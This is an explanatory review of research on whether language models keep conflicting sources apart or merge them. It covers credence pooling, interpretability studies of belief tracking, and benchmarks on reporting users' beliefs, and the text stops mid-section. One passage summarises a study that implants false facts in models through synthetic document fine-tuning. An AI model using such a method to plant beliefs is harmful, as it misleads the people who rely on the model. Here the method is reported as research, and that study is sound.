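# Do language models track who asserted what, or merge conflicting sources into one belief?

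## What would it mean for a model to keep its sources apart?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from books, web pages, forum threads and news reports by millions of authors, who contradict each other. Some pages describe a round Earth and some a flat one. The text a user gives the trained model can also contain conflicting claims, such as two documents that give different dates for the same event, or a story in which one character believes something that another knows to be false.

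A model might keep each claim attached to whoever made it, or it might blend the claims into one answer and lose track of who said what. The difference matters to anyone who wants to train a model to be truthful or to know what the model itself takes to be true.

### How a language model computes and learns

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a long stack of processing steps called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms the vector at each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer,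 the model uses the vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". For an answer to depend on who said something, information about the speaker has to reach that final token.

The weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each layer does. During pre-training, developers feed the model the opening of a passage and adjust the weights so that the actual next token gets slightly more probability. This procedure doesn't directly reward truth. A flat-earth pamphlet and an astronomy textbook are both text to predict, and a model will predict both better if its internal state reflects which one it is processing. This is a reason to expect training to preserve some information about sources, though only as much as helps prediction.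 Fine-tuning is further training toward a narrower goal. For chat assistants, it usually includes a stage in which people rate answers and developers train the model to produce answers more like the highly rated ones.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The context is the text a user supplies, plus what the model has produced in the current session.

Researchers in this field often use linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations, the vectors inside it while it runs. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones picks out a "truth direction". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. For example, researchers run the model on "Anna says the shop is open"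 and again on "Anna says the shop is closed", copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the model's answer about what Anna said flips.

### Where the disagreement can sit

The standard sorting of knowledge conflicts comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, and it goes by location:

- Context-memory conflict: the context contradicts parametric knowledge. This morning's article names a new prime minister and the weights still favour the old one. Xu and colleagues give stale training data and planted misinformation as the main causes.
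- Inter-context conflict: two passages in the context contradict each other.
- Intra-memory conflict: the disagreement lies within parametric knowledge. It shows up when the same question in different words gets different answers, and the survey traces it to inconsistencies in the training text.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this scheme. It introduces a benchmark for agents whose stored memories clash with their procedural skills, and classifies that problem as inter-context conflict. Researchers have studied context-memory conflict much more than intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists several studies of the former and only two notable earlier ones of the latter.

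The question is hardest for what a model stores in its weights. When two documents in a prompt disagree, the model can still attend to both, including the names of their sources. After training, it has no such text to go back to. The definition of intra-memory conflict also counts a model as conflicted if it gives different answers because one phrasing sounds like a physicist and another like a crank, even though that model may be keeping its sources apart rather well.

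### Four possibilities

Suppose source A asserts something and source B denies it. A model could end up in any of four conditions.

A model could keep its sources apart by recording who made each claim, for example that A says yes and B says no. It could then report either view on request and still reach its own conclusion, just as a juror can remember what both witnesses said and still reach a verdict.

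A model could give source-conditional answers, which change with cues about whose view is being expressed. It could do this without an explicit record of who holds which view. It might be unable to name who holds each one and still write like source A whenever the text looks like A's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises one theory of why this would happen, the "Persona Selection Model". According to this theory, pre-training inclines a model to embody the writer of a text, so it constantly settles on a fitting persona, meaning the character or kind of author whose text it is producing.

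A model could form a pooled belief, which is a single credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) equal to a weighted average of the sources' views. Nobody can recover the separate views from that average.

The model could also reproduce only one source's view. It would then output A's claim everywhere, even in text that is plainly B's.

A model could keep sources apart on some topics and merge them on others. For example, it could have a clear record of what Ptolemy and Copernicus each believed, but combine conflicting figures for a provincial town's population into one estimate.

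People also have to keep their sources apart, an ability psychologists call source monitoring. According to Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring*, a memory typically doesn't include a record of its origin, so people infer the origin from features such as how much perceptual detail the memory has. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so probably heard it on the radio. These inferences fail more often when the sources are similar or the person was paying attention to something else at the time. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) had 102 people watch five mock witnesses describe the same assault, each giving four details that no other witness gave. Participants were poor at remembering which witness had given each detail, whether or not they had also been composing follow-up questions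 while watching. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) applies the related term "source amnesia" to language models. Its example is LLaMA-2 7B, a small and now old model, which described detritivores correctly enough but cited a nonexistent paper when asked for a citation. The parallel with people is loose, because the invented citation shows only that the model could not name a source, and its answers might still vary with cues about the source.

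### A worked example

Let source A give a claim credence 0.9 and source B give it 0.1, and let A have weight 0.8 and B weight 0.2. A model that pools them has the credence

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

A model that has merged nothing can produce the same number when it sees only the question, with no hint about whose text it is continuing. If authors like A wrote 80% of the training text that follows such questions, the best prediction for "yes" is again 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Here 0.8 is the chance that A is the one writing, whereas in the pool it is the weight given to A's opinion.

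A common way of measuring credence will not separate the two. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every assenting reply, and divide by the total probability of assenting and dissenting replies together:

credence(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If "yes" and its variants get a probability of 0.37, "no" and its variants get 0.13, and evasions get the rest, the credence is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.13) = 0.74. Both models would give this credence however many times we asked the question, so we have to change something in the context to tell them apart.

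| Cue in the context | Pooled belief | Views kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The text is A's | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| The text is B's | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| A phrase four times as common in B's writing | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The phrase multiplies B's weight by four, from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as A's weight. Each source then gets half of the total weight, so the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

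The cue can also be something the model wrote a moment earlier. If A and B also assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a second claim, and nothing else links the two claims, a model that keeps their views apart answers "yes" to both with probability 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65. The probability of a second "yes" is therefore 0.65 / 0.74, or about 0.88, after a "yes" and about 0.35 after a "no", because the first answer changes how likely each author is. With a pooled belief, the probability would be 0.74 in both cases.

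If the answer changes with the cue, the test shows that the separate views are recoverable, but not whether the model also has a view of its own. An atheist, for example, can answer accurately on behalf of a believer. Distinguishing the model's own view from those it can express for others is part of the problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. If the answer doesn't change, the separate views may be gone, or the cue may have been too weak to identify the source.

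### Three things people call averaging

It is easy to hear that a model "averages its sources" and agree without having settled what that means.

Sometimes keeping sources apart means that a model's answers vary when it is sampled repeatedly. In a hundred runs, for example, it might answer "yes" 74 times and "no" 26 times, with no single answer combining the two.

Merging sometimes means giving a compromise answer. For example, if one source dates a bridge to 1900 and another to 1920, the model might write "around 1910", a date neither source gave. The model may have blended the two claims, but it could equally still represent them separately and compromise out of a conversational habit learned in fine-tuning.

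The sense of merging that matters for belief is a merged credence, a single internal degree of belief that governs whatever the model does with the claim. A merged credence differs from a spread in how the model bets. If a bet is worth taking only when the claim is more than 80% likely, a model with a merged credence of 0.74 should refuse it every time. A model that picks one of its sources anew on each run will write as A in about eight runs out of ten, and in those runs it will accept the bet, because A's credence is 0.9.

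Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a related experiment. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each case. Some asked for a probability, while others offered bets or set a threshold for acting. The researchers inferred one hidden number per case, the supposed degree of belief, from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and the strongest models came close to switching their choice at a fixed threshold. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought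 no detectable improvement.

This result fits a single merged credence better than a model that picks anew between a believer's view and a doubter's for each prompt, which would not produce such a clean switch. But the prompts varied the decision while keeping the apparent author the same, so a model that held several separate views and consistently answered from one by default would probably have passed too.

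### Is there anyone in the library?

*GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a forum post about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, argues that asking what a model believes is a category error, like asking what a library believes. A library can hold two books that contradict each other without any problem, because it only stores them. The author expected GPT-3 to pick at random between two equally popular versions of a poem, and to describe the Earth differently depending on whether the preceding text read like school science or a flat-earth rant.

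Comparing the model to a library suggests both that it has no views of its own and that it preserves the views of different authors, as a library does by keeping books with their authors' names on them. The first can be true without the second. The post itself describes GPT-3 as a lossy memory that can mix up material from different sources. Such a memory would have no opinions, but it would also lose track of who held which view.

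*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives the most careful statement of the library view, which it calls "bibliotechnism". The view develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like the printing press, and pass on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald think the view can account for sentences nobody has written before, because a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text that shaped it. They think new names are harder to account for. Asked to choose a real historical figure and invent a new name for him, GPT-4 told the story of one "Marion Starlight", who is recognisably Robespierre. No author had used that name for Robespierre, so the model could not have copied the reference from anyone. The reference would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and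 intentions.

Whether a language model has beliefs depends on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well, which means predicting it accurately, across many circumstances, and without unmanageable calculation. This definition doesn't require consciousness.

Hofweber and colleagues land somewhere between the two camps. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, and the snow knows nothing about wildlife. What turns a representation into a belief, they argue, is that it is supposed to be true: a false belief is defective, whereas a false daydream is not. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model are supposed to predict text, and since the text contradicts itself, there is no reason to demand consistency from the model either. Fine-tuning that rewards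 truthful answers gives those states a new job, and they can then become beliefs. (They concede that raters reward what the raters believe to be true, which is not quite the same thing.)

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what a system was trained for does not determine how it performs the task. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. This counters the claim that a text predictor cannot track truth. It has less force against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a pre-trained model may contain an accurate model of the world and deny only that falsehood would count as a fault in it. If they are right, answers from purely pre-trained models should shift freely with the apparent author, and fine-tuned assistants should have more of a single view.

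### A working sense of belief

Most of the experiments don't require settling any of this. They can use a working definition that doesn't involve consciousness: a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and defends it when asked in many different ways.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed measurements of a similar idea, which they call belief depth. They implanted false facts in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. Besides asking direct questions, they tested whether the false temperature appeared in code for a smart oven or affected an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, whether it survived a four-turn debate with an opponent, and whether a probe classified it as genuine knowledge. Facts supplied only in the prompt influenced the model's work, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged.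 Synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated articles and textbooks that treat the claim as true, often made the facts much more resistant to challenge. The results could still be inconsistent. A model trained this way to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

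So belief in this sense comes in degrees, and confidence on a single question is a poor guide to it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well the support for a claim persists alongside a model's other commitments. Among claims that a model rated equally probable, the less stable claims moved more, on average, when someone challenged them in conversation. This held in 83.3% of the model-and-domain pairings, across 12 models and three domains.

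It is also unclear whether the belief should belong to the trained network, the network in the middle of one conversation, the persona it has taken on there, or something else. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason, branched the reasoning into several continuations, and compared the beliefs they elicited from each. Beliefs shifted appreciably as the model reasoned, enough that it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the underlying network.

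## How does a model link each claim to its holder while reading a text?

Researchers have used very short stories about what characters believe to trace how information about who holds a claim reaches the final token. Many of these stories adapt tests that psychologists use with children. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

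### A story about two drinks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalToM, a dataset of such stories. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.) In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. After the story comes a question, such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", and then "Answer:". The instructions say that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". So the right answer is "beer" for Bob and the bottle, and "unknown" for Bob and the cup.

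The stories are this bare because patching experiments need pairs of texts that differ in one controlled respect. In a richer story, changing one detail will often contradict later events. For example, if a flood starts because a character opens a gate, the rest of the story makes no sense when the gate stays shut.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta with 80 layers. It answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and 92% when the story also specified who could see whom. The 8-billion-parameter version answered only 35% and 9% correctly, respectively. The researchers patched only stories that the model answered correctly, so their findings explain how a model succeeds at this task but provide little evidence about how others fail.

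### How a lookback works

When the model reads the story, it can't know what the question will be. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore helps to leave information at the tokens of the story in a form that later tokens can find. They call the resulting process a lookback, and it has four parts:

- An ordering ID is a component of a token's vector that encodes whether a character, object or drink is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first. Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
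- An address is a copy of one or more ordering IDs at a token in the story.
- A payload is the information that sits beside the address.
- A pointer is another copy of the same ordering IDs at a later token, which needs the payload.

Attention matches a pointer to its address. Each attention head computes a query from the later token's vector and a key from each earlier token's vector, and it attends most strongly to the tokens whose keys have a high dot product with the query. A pointer produces a query that has a high dot product with the key of its own address, so the head attends to the token with that address and copies its payload to the later token.

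The model uses two lookbacks to answer the question about Bob and the bottle. In the binding lookback, the address at the token "beer" consists of the ordering IDs for Bob ("first character") and the bottle ("first object"). The payload is the drink's own ordering ID, "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their ordering IDs to the final token, where they form the pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the final token receives "first drink".

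The answer lookback then uses the ordering ID "first drink" as a pointer to find the word itself. The token "beer" holds the same ID as an address, this time with the word "beer" as its payload. Attention fetches the word, and the model outputs it.

So the model stores Bob's belief at the token for the thing he believes and labels it with his place in the story. For Bob and the cup, the pointer would be "first character, second object", which matches neither address, consistent with the correct answer, "unknown".

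### An answer that neither run gave

The best evidence for this account comes from a patching experiment. Suppose the model reads the story above and answers "coffee" when asked about Carla's cup. A second story introduces Carla and her cup first and replaces both drinks. Her cup now holds tea, and the model answers "tea". For 80 such pairs of stories, the researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

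When they patched after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. By then the final token holds the word itself, so the patch carries over the other run's answer. When they patched anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which neither run had answered and which doesn't occur in the second story.

The result makes sense once we ask what the copied vector could have contained.

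| If the copied vector encodes | The patched run should answer |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | tea |
| The name "Carla" | coffee |
| "The first drink" | beer |

In the second story, Carla's tea is the first drink. The patch moves "first drink" into the original run, where the later layers look up the first drink of the original story and find beer. The model switches from the ordering ID to the word between layers 52 and 56.

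Prakash and colleagues worked backwards through the earlier steps in the same way. The ordering IDs of characters and objects are present at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. One of these experiments also tested whether the address and pointer come from the same source. If they do, swapping the ordering IDs at the character and object tokens should have little effect on its own, because the address and pointer both change and still match. The swap did have little effect. When the researchers also held the drink tokens fixed, so that the addresses kept the old IDs while the pointer took the new ones, the model gave the other drink.

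The same patches worked on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which comes from a different developer. In preliminary results on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more natural stories, the pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, almost the same range. But the directions in activation space that carried it differed a lot from those in CausalToM. The procedure seems to recur across kinds of story, but a detector built on one kind may fail on another.

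### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," so Bob should know about the coffee. The model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. It forms a visibility ID at that sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and passes another to later tokens as a pointer.

To test this, the researchers took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and patched in activations from one in which he could. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both places were patched. This is what we'd expect if the model matches the address to the pointer in those layers, since replacing only one of them leaves two IDs that don't match.

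The visibility lookback may retrieve the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let the model then find that character's drink. The evidence is consistent with this, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm it.

### Two values for the same object

In CausalToM, each of the two characters handles a different container, so they never contradict each other. Conflicting sources are harder because the text then contains two candidate answers to the same question.

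Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts that say the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. They searched models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families for small parts of the activations that change the model's answer when copied from one run to another.

The researchers found two parts. The first, a value slot, holds the colour but doesn't distinguish the colour Anna believes the cup to be from its real colour. A patch fitted to questions about her belief kept about 90% of its effect on questions about reality. The second, which they call a router, sits at the end of the question and selects which of the two colours the model outputs. To check that the router carries no colour itself, they copied it from a text about a different object in a different colour. The model never output that colour. In every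 case, its answer switched between Anna's colour and the real colour of the cup in the text it was reading. When the researchers erased the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

In this account, the model can fill the slot in two ways. It uses a lookback if it has to infer the belief from what Anna saw, but if the text states the belief outright, the value enters the slot directly. Changing whom the character saw flipped an inferred belief in 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about what she saw had almost no effect on stated beliefs. The stated case matters more for conflicting sources, because speakers and documents mostly state their claims.

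A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends this to colours in paintings, in the past and in hypothetical situations. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, a subspace fitted to control one of these kinds of text also controlled the others well above chance. For reported speech, the kind closest to source attribution, the evidence comes mainly from probes. A probe that distinguishes belief from reality also works well on what someone said.

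Both papers mostly compare one view with reality, though. It remains open whether the routers for two rival views are separate, as when source A says blue and source B says red. "Reality" in these texts is also only what the narrator asserts. When the question named no view, the models gave the narrator's colour 75 to 100% of the time.

### Two characters at one token

Lookbacks keep Bob's and Carla's beliefs separate partly by storing them at different tokens. A model might need both beliefs at the same token to weigh one against the other. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about more than one character.

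They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Each character's description has four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence, and trained a probe to predict from each recording the traits of all the characters described so far.

An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights per trait, so it assumes that a trait such as patience looks the same in the activations whichever character has it. The multi-slot probe has several complete sets of weights, called slots. For each character, the probe uses the activations to give every slot a share, with the shares adding up to one. Each slot scores all 15 traits, and the probe averages the slots' scores, weighted by share, and converts the results into probabilities. Training sets the shares and the weights together,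 and nobody specifies what any slot should represent.

One slot predicted 29.7% of the traits correctly across all characters and positions, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two slots reached 47.0% and four reached 56.3%. The first slot had learned to read the traits of the character being described, and the second those of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two slots read nearly perpendicular directions, and the activations for "the current character is patient" barely resemble those for "the previous character is patient". Accuracy was close to perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and lower for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

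### Information that the model has but doesn't use

The prior-entity slot has narrow uses. In a list that includes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", Bob's tokens also encode that the previous character was Alice, who is tall. The model uses this information to say who came after Alice and to judge whether two adjacent characters have opposite traits.

A probe can read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't use that information to say whether anyone in the list is tall, or what the tall character is called. Bogdan and Lindsey ran one version of the list in which Alice was tall and another in which she was funny. When they copied the activations at Alice's tokens from the first run to the second, the model shifted towards reporting that someone was tall. Copying the activations at Bob's tokens had almost no effect.

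Researchers train a probe to find the information, but the model's own later layers can only use a direction that they learned to read for some purpose in training. The model can name the tall character by attending directly to Alice's tokens, so training puts little pressure on it to learn a second route through Bob's. Steele and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what the model uses. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, yet the value slot at that word controlled both answers in the same way.

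A probe might very accurately identify from a token's activations that the user made a claim, even when the model's answers don't reflect that information.

Bogdan and Lindsey also ran conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. Another slot held only the older characters that the current speaker had introduced, so its contents switched between the user's characters and the assistant's as the turns alternated. No slot was fixed to the user or to the assistant. A probe trained only on user turns to detect the user's earlier characters could therefore pick up the assistant's characters when applied to an assistant turn.

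These extra slots warrant caution because they differed between the Qwen and Llama families and became less clear when a turn described several characters. They also concern a character's traits, which are related to, but not the same as, who asserted what. When the assistant or the user described themselves in the first person, the model stored their traits the same way as anyone else's.

### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

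If models can't freely use two characters' information at one token, they should struggle with sentences that require it. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with prompts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model must then complete a sentence like "Bob is the one who prepares", where the answer is "drinks". People find this task easy.

The task is hard for the model because "food" comes last. The model can link Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming to the food only at that token or just after, so one token has to hold both links. Even a score of 75% would not show that it holds both, because a model that stored one link and guessed the other would get half the questions right for certain and half of the rest by luck (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

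Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the original test. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made mistakes regularly. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they did much better when the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), since each link can then be stored at a different name. So grammar and vocabulary didn't cause the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, mostly passed the original test.

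Nobody knows how the models did this. They might store both links at "food" in separate directions, or store one of them at the neighbouring full stop, which would avoid the problem. The models also had to answer immediately. A model allowed to write out its reasoning first can restate the facts one at a time, which turns the hard version of the test into the easy one.

### Probes for what a character believes

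The first evidence that models represent characters' beliefs separately came from probes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, including one about a barista named Noor who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and in one version Noor doesn't notice. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains, and trained two probes on each attention head. One probe predicted whether the statement was true according to Noor, and the other predicted whether it was true according to an observer who knows everything.

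Many attention heads encoded the observer's view. Probes for Noor's view did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a small group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both views, so a probe could detect whether Noor and the observer agreed.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction for "true for Noor, false for the observer". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions where the character had a false belief, but fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The push seems to have made DeepSeek-7B attribute false beliefs more often, whether or not the character held one.

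Such probes might find a pattern in almost any large set of activations, so Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran control tasks across different model sizes, training methods and prompts. They concluded that the belief representations have real structure, and that larger and fine-tuned models have better ones. But even prompt changes that kept the meaning the same could damage these representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in a review of the probe studies, locates this weakness in the representation of another person's belief, which shifts with the wording, while the all-knowing view stays fairly stable.

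This asymmetry matters for source attribution, since what "A says" is closer to Noor's belief than to the observer's. Zhu and colleagues describe the observer's view as the model's own belief, an assumption that matters for truth directions. There are also signs that a model's record of one character can affect its record of another. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked Olmo2 13b about a character who always knew where an object was. The model's answers were still influenced by what the other character knew and by verbs like "thinks".

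### Longer texts, and texts that are gone

These results are good evidence that capable models keep separate records of who believes what within a few sentences. A model that only blended Bob's and Carla's drinks could not produce the "beer" result, and Steele and colleagues' router would have nothing to select between if the model held a single pooled credence.

How models handle more holders is less clear. Prakash and colleagues tested stories with three characters. Their models still handled the stories in which no character could see another, but none reliably solved those in which some could.

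Ordering IDs seem to work less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of up to 20 pairs in the style of "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and patched the vectors used for retrieval. Position determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the small Gemma model they studied most closely, and the signal spread over neighbouring positions. Models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that finds the entry containing the name in the question and one that uses a pointer straight to the answer word. A combination of all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement, and the same mixture appeared in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. If speakers work like list entries, position will help a model retrieve the claims of the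 first or last of 20 witnesses more than those of the eleventh, for whom the model will depend more on the witness's name.

Distance between a claim and its holder's name is another difficulty. In the experiments so far, the name is usually in the same sentence as the claim or close to it, but a report may name its author only once, on the first page. Steele and colleagues found that the link between an object and its colour was only weakly readable at a later mention of the object, and not readable at all after about 16 sentences of filler. The model may not have lost the link, since the original sentence is still in the context and the model can read it again when a question comes. GPT-4.1 and other large models kept track of eight objects with two colours each, one real and one in a painting, without mixing any up. But nobody has traced a lookback from a claim deep inside a long document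 to the author's name at the front.

A model can't use rereading to link claims it learned in training to their holders, because the original text is no longer in its context. There is no token "beer" for the model to attend to, and an ordering ID such as "second character" means nothing outside the text that set the order. If the weights do link a claim to its author, they must do so in some other way, and none of these patching experiments tested for such a link.

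## How accurately do models report who said or believes something?

A model can store Bob's belief separately from Carla's and still give the wrong answer when asked what Bob believes. It may encode who made a claim but fail to retrieve that information when asked, or the information may be available but have no effect on the answer. A model may also fail to encode who made the claim in either its activations or its notes.

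A model can give the same wrong answer whether it fails to use its record of the source or has no such record. An instruction may be enough to fix the first problem, but it can't restore a missing record.

### What the user believes

The best-known test of belief reports is KaBLE, a benchmark by Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues. It uses 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In one task the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" even when X is false, because the question is about what the user believes. Other tasks give the belief to someone else ("Mary believes that X") or ask directly whether X is true.

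The journal version of the study covers 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The researchers compared models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models.

| | Before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
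| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop for false beliefs, "I believe" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop for false beliefs, "Mary believes" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so their errors with "I believe" don't come from a general inability to separate a false claim from the person who holds it, although the study's title could give that impression. The researchers noted that models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. A chat assistant often has good reason to correct a user who is wrong, but less reason to correct Mary, who isn't in the conversation.

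In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested whether models were answering a different question from the one in the prompt. They used ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 18 expressions, including "believe", "am certain", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt".

A model that checks whether X is true, and answers "no" whenever the user's attitude to X is mistaken, will fail on false claims the user believes and true claims the user doubts. The models' results roughly fit this pattern. With "believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones, and the gap was about 50 points with "vaguely remember" and "am certain". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones.

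Models also seem more likely to correct users who say they are certain. When users said they were from 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were at least 73% accurate on both true and false claims. When users said they were 100% confident, the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones.

The models' written reasoning supports this. When a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B objected that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, and answered "no". In a sample of 9,000 responses, about 43% checked the fact like this. On false claims, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

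The reasoning a model gives with a wrong answer may not have caused the error, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. For the four plainest expressions ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false claims was initially 48%. Telling the model to check the facts first lowered this to 37%, and telling it that fact-checking was not its job raised it to 81%. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an earlier version of the work submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML, tested nine models and reported a rise from 51% to 88%.

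The instruction added no information about what the user believed, so most of these errors look like cases of ignoring the source. The model may have the user's view available while the router that Steele and colleagues found selects reality instead, but nobody has run their patching tests on these prompts.

The correct answer is always "yes", which weakens the instruction result. Nguyen and Salim shuffled the order of the options, so a preference for the first option can't explain the gain. But an instruction that only made models more likely to answer "yes" would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim suggest asking "Do I not believe that X?" as a next step, which would help to rule this out.

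Another of their experiments is harder to explain by agreeableness. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. Its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging the same kind of false claim to be false fell only from 83% to 80%. This is causal evidence that the claim was distracting the model from the question. However, the intervention clearly helped only this model out of the ten tested.

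The models also differed a lot. With "believe", Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93% of false beliefs. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a much newer model, acknowledged only 33%, but this rose to 96% with the instruction not to check facts. So newer models aren't reliably better at this, and the failure probably depends on how their developers trained them to respond to falsehoods. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models.

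### The model's own words and the user's

Every conversation with a chatbot has at least two sources, the user and the model. If the model attributes its own earlier guess to the user, it may then treat the guess as established. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined "reality monitoring". It is a special case of the source monitoring described earlier.

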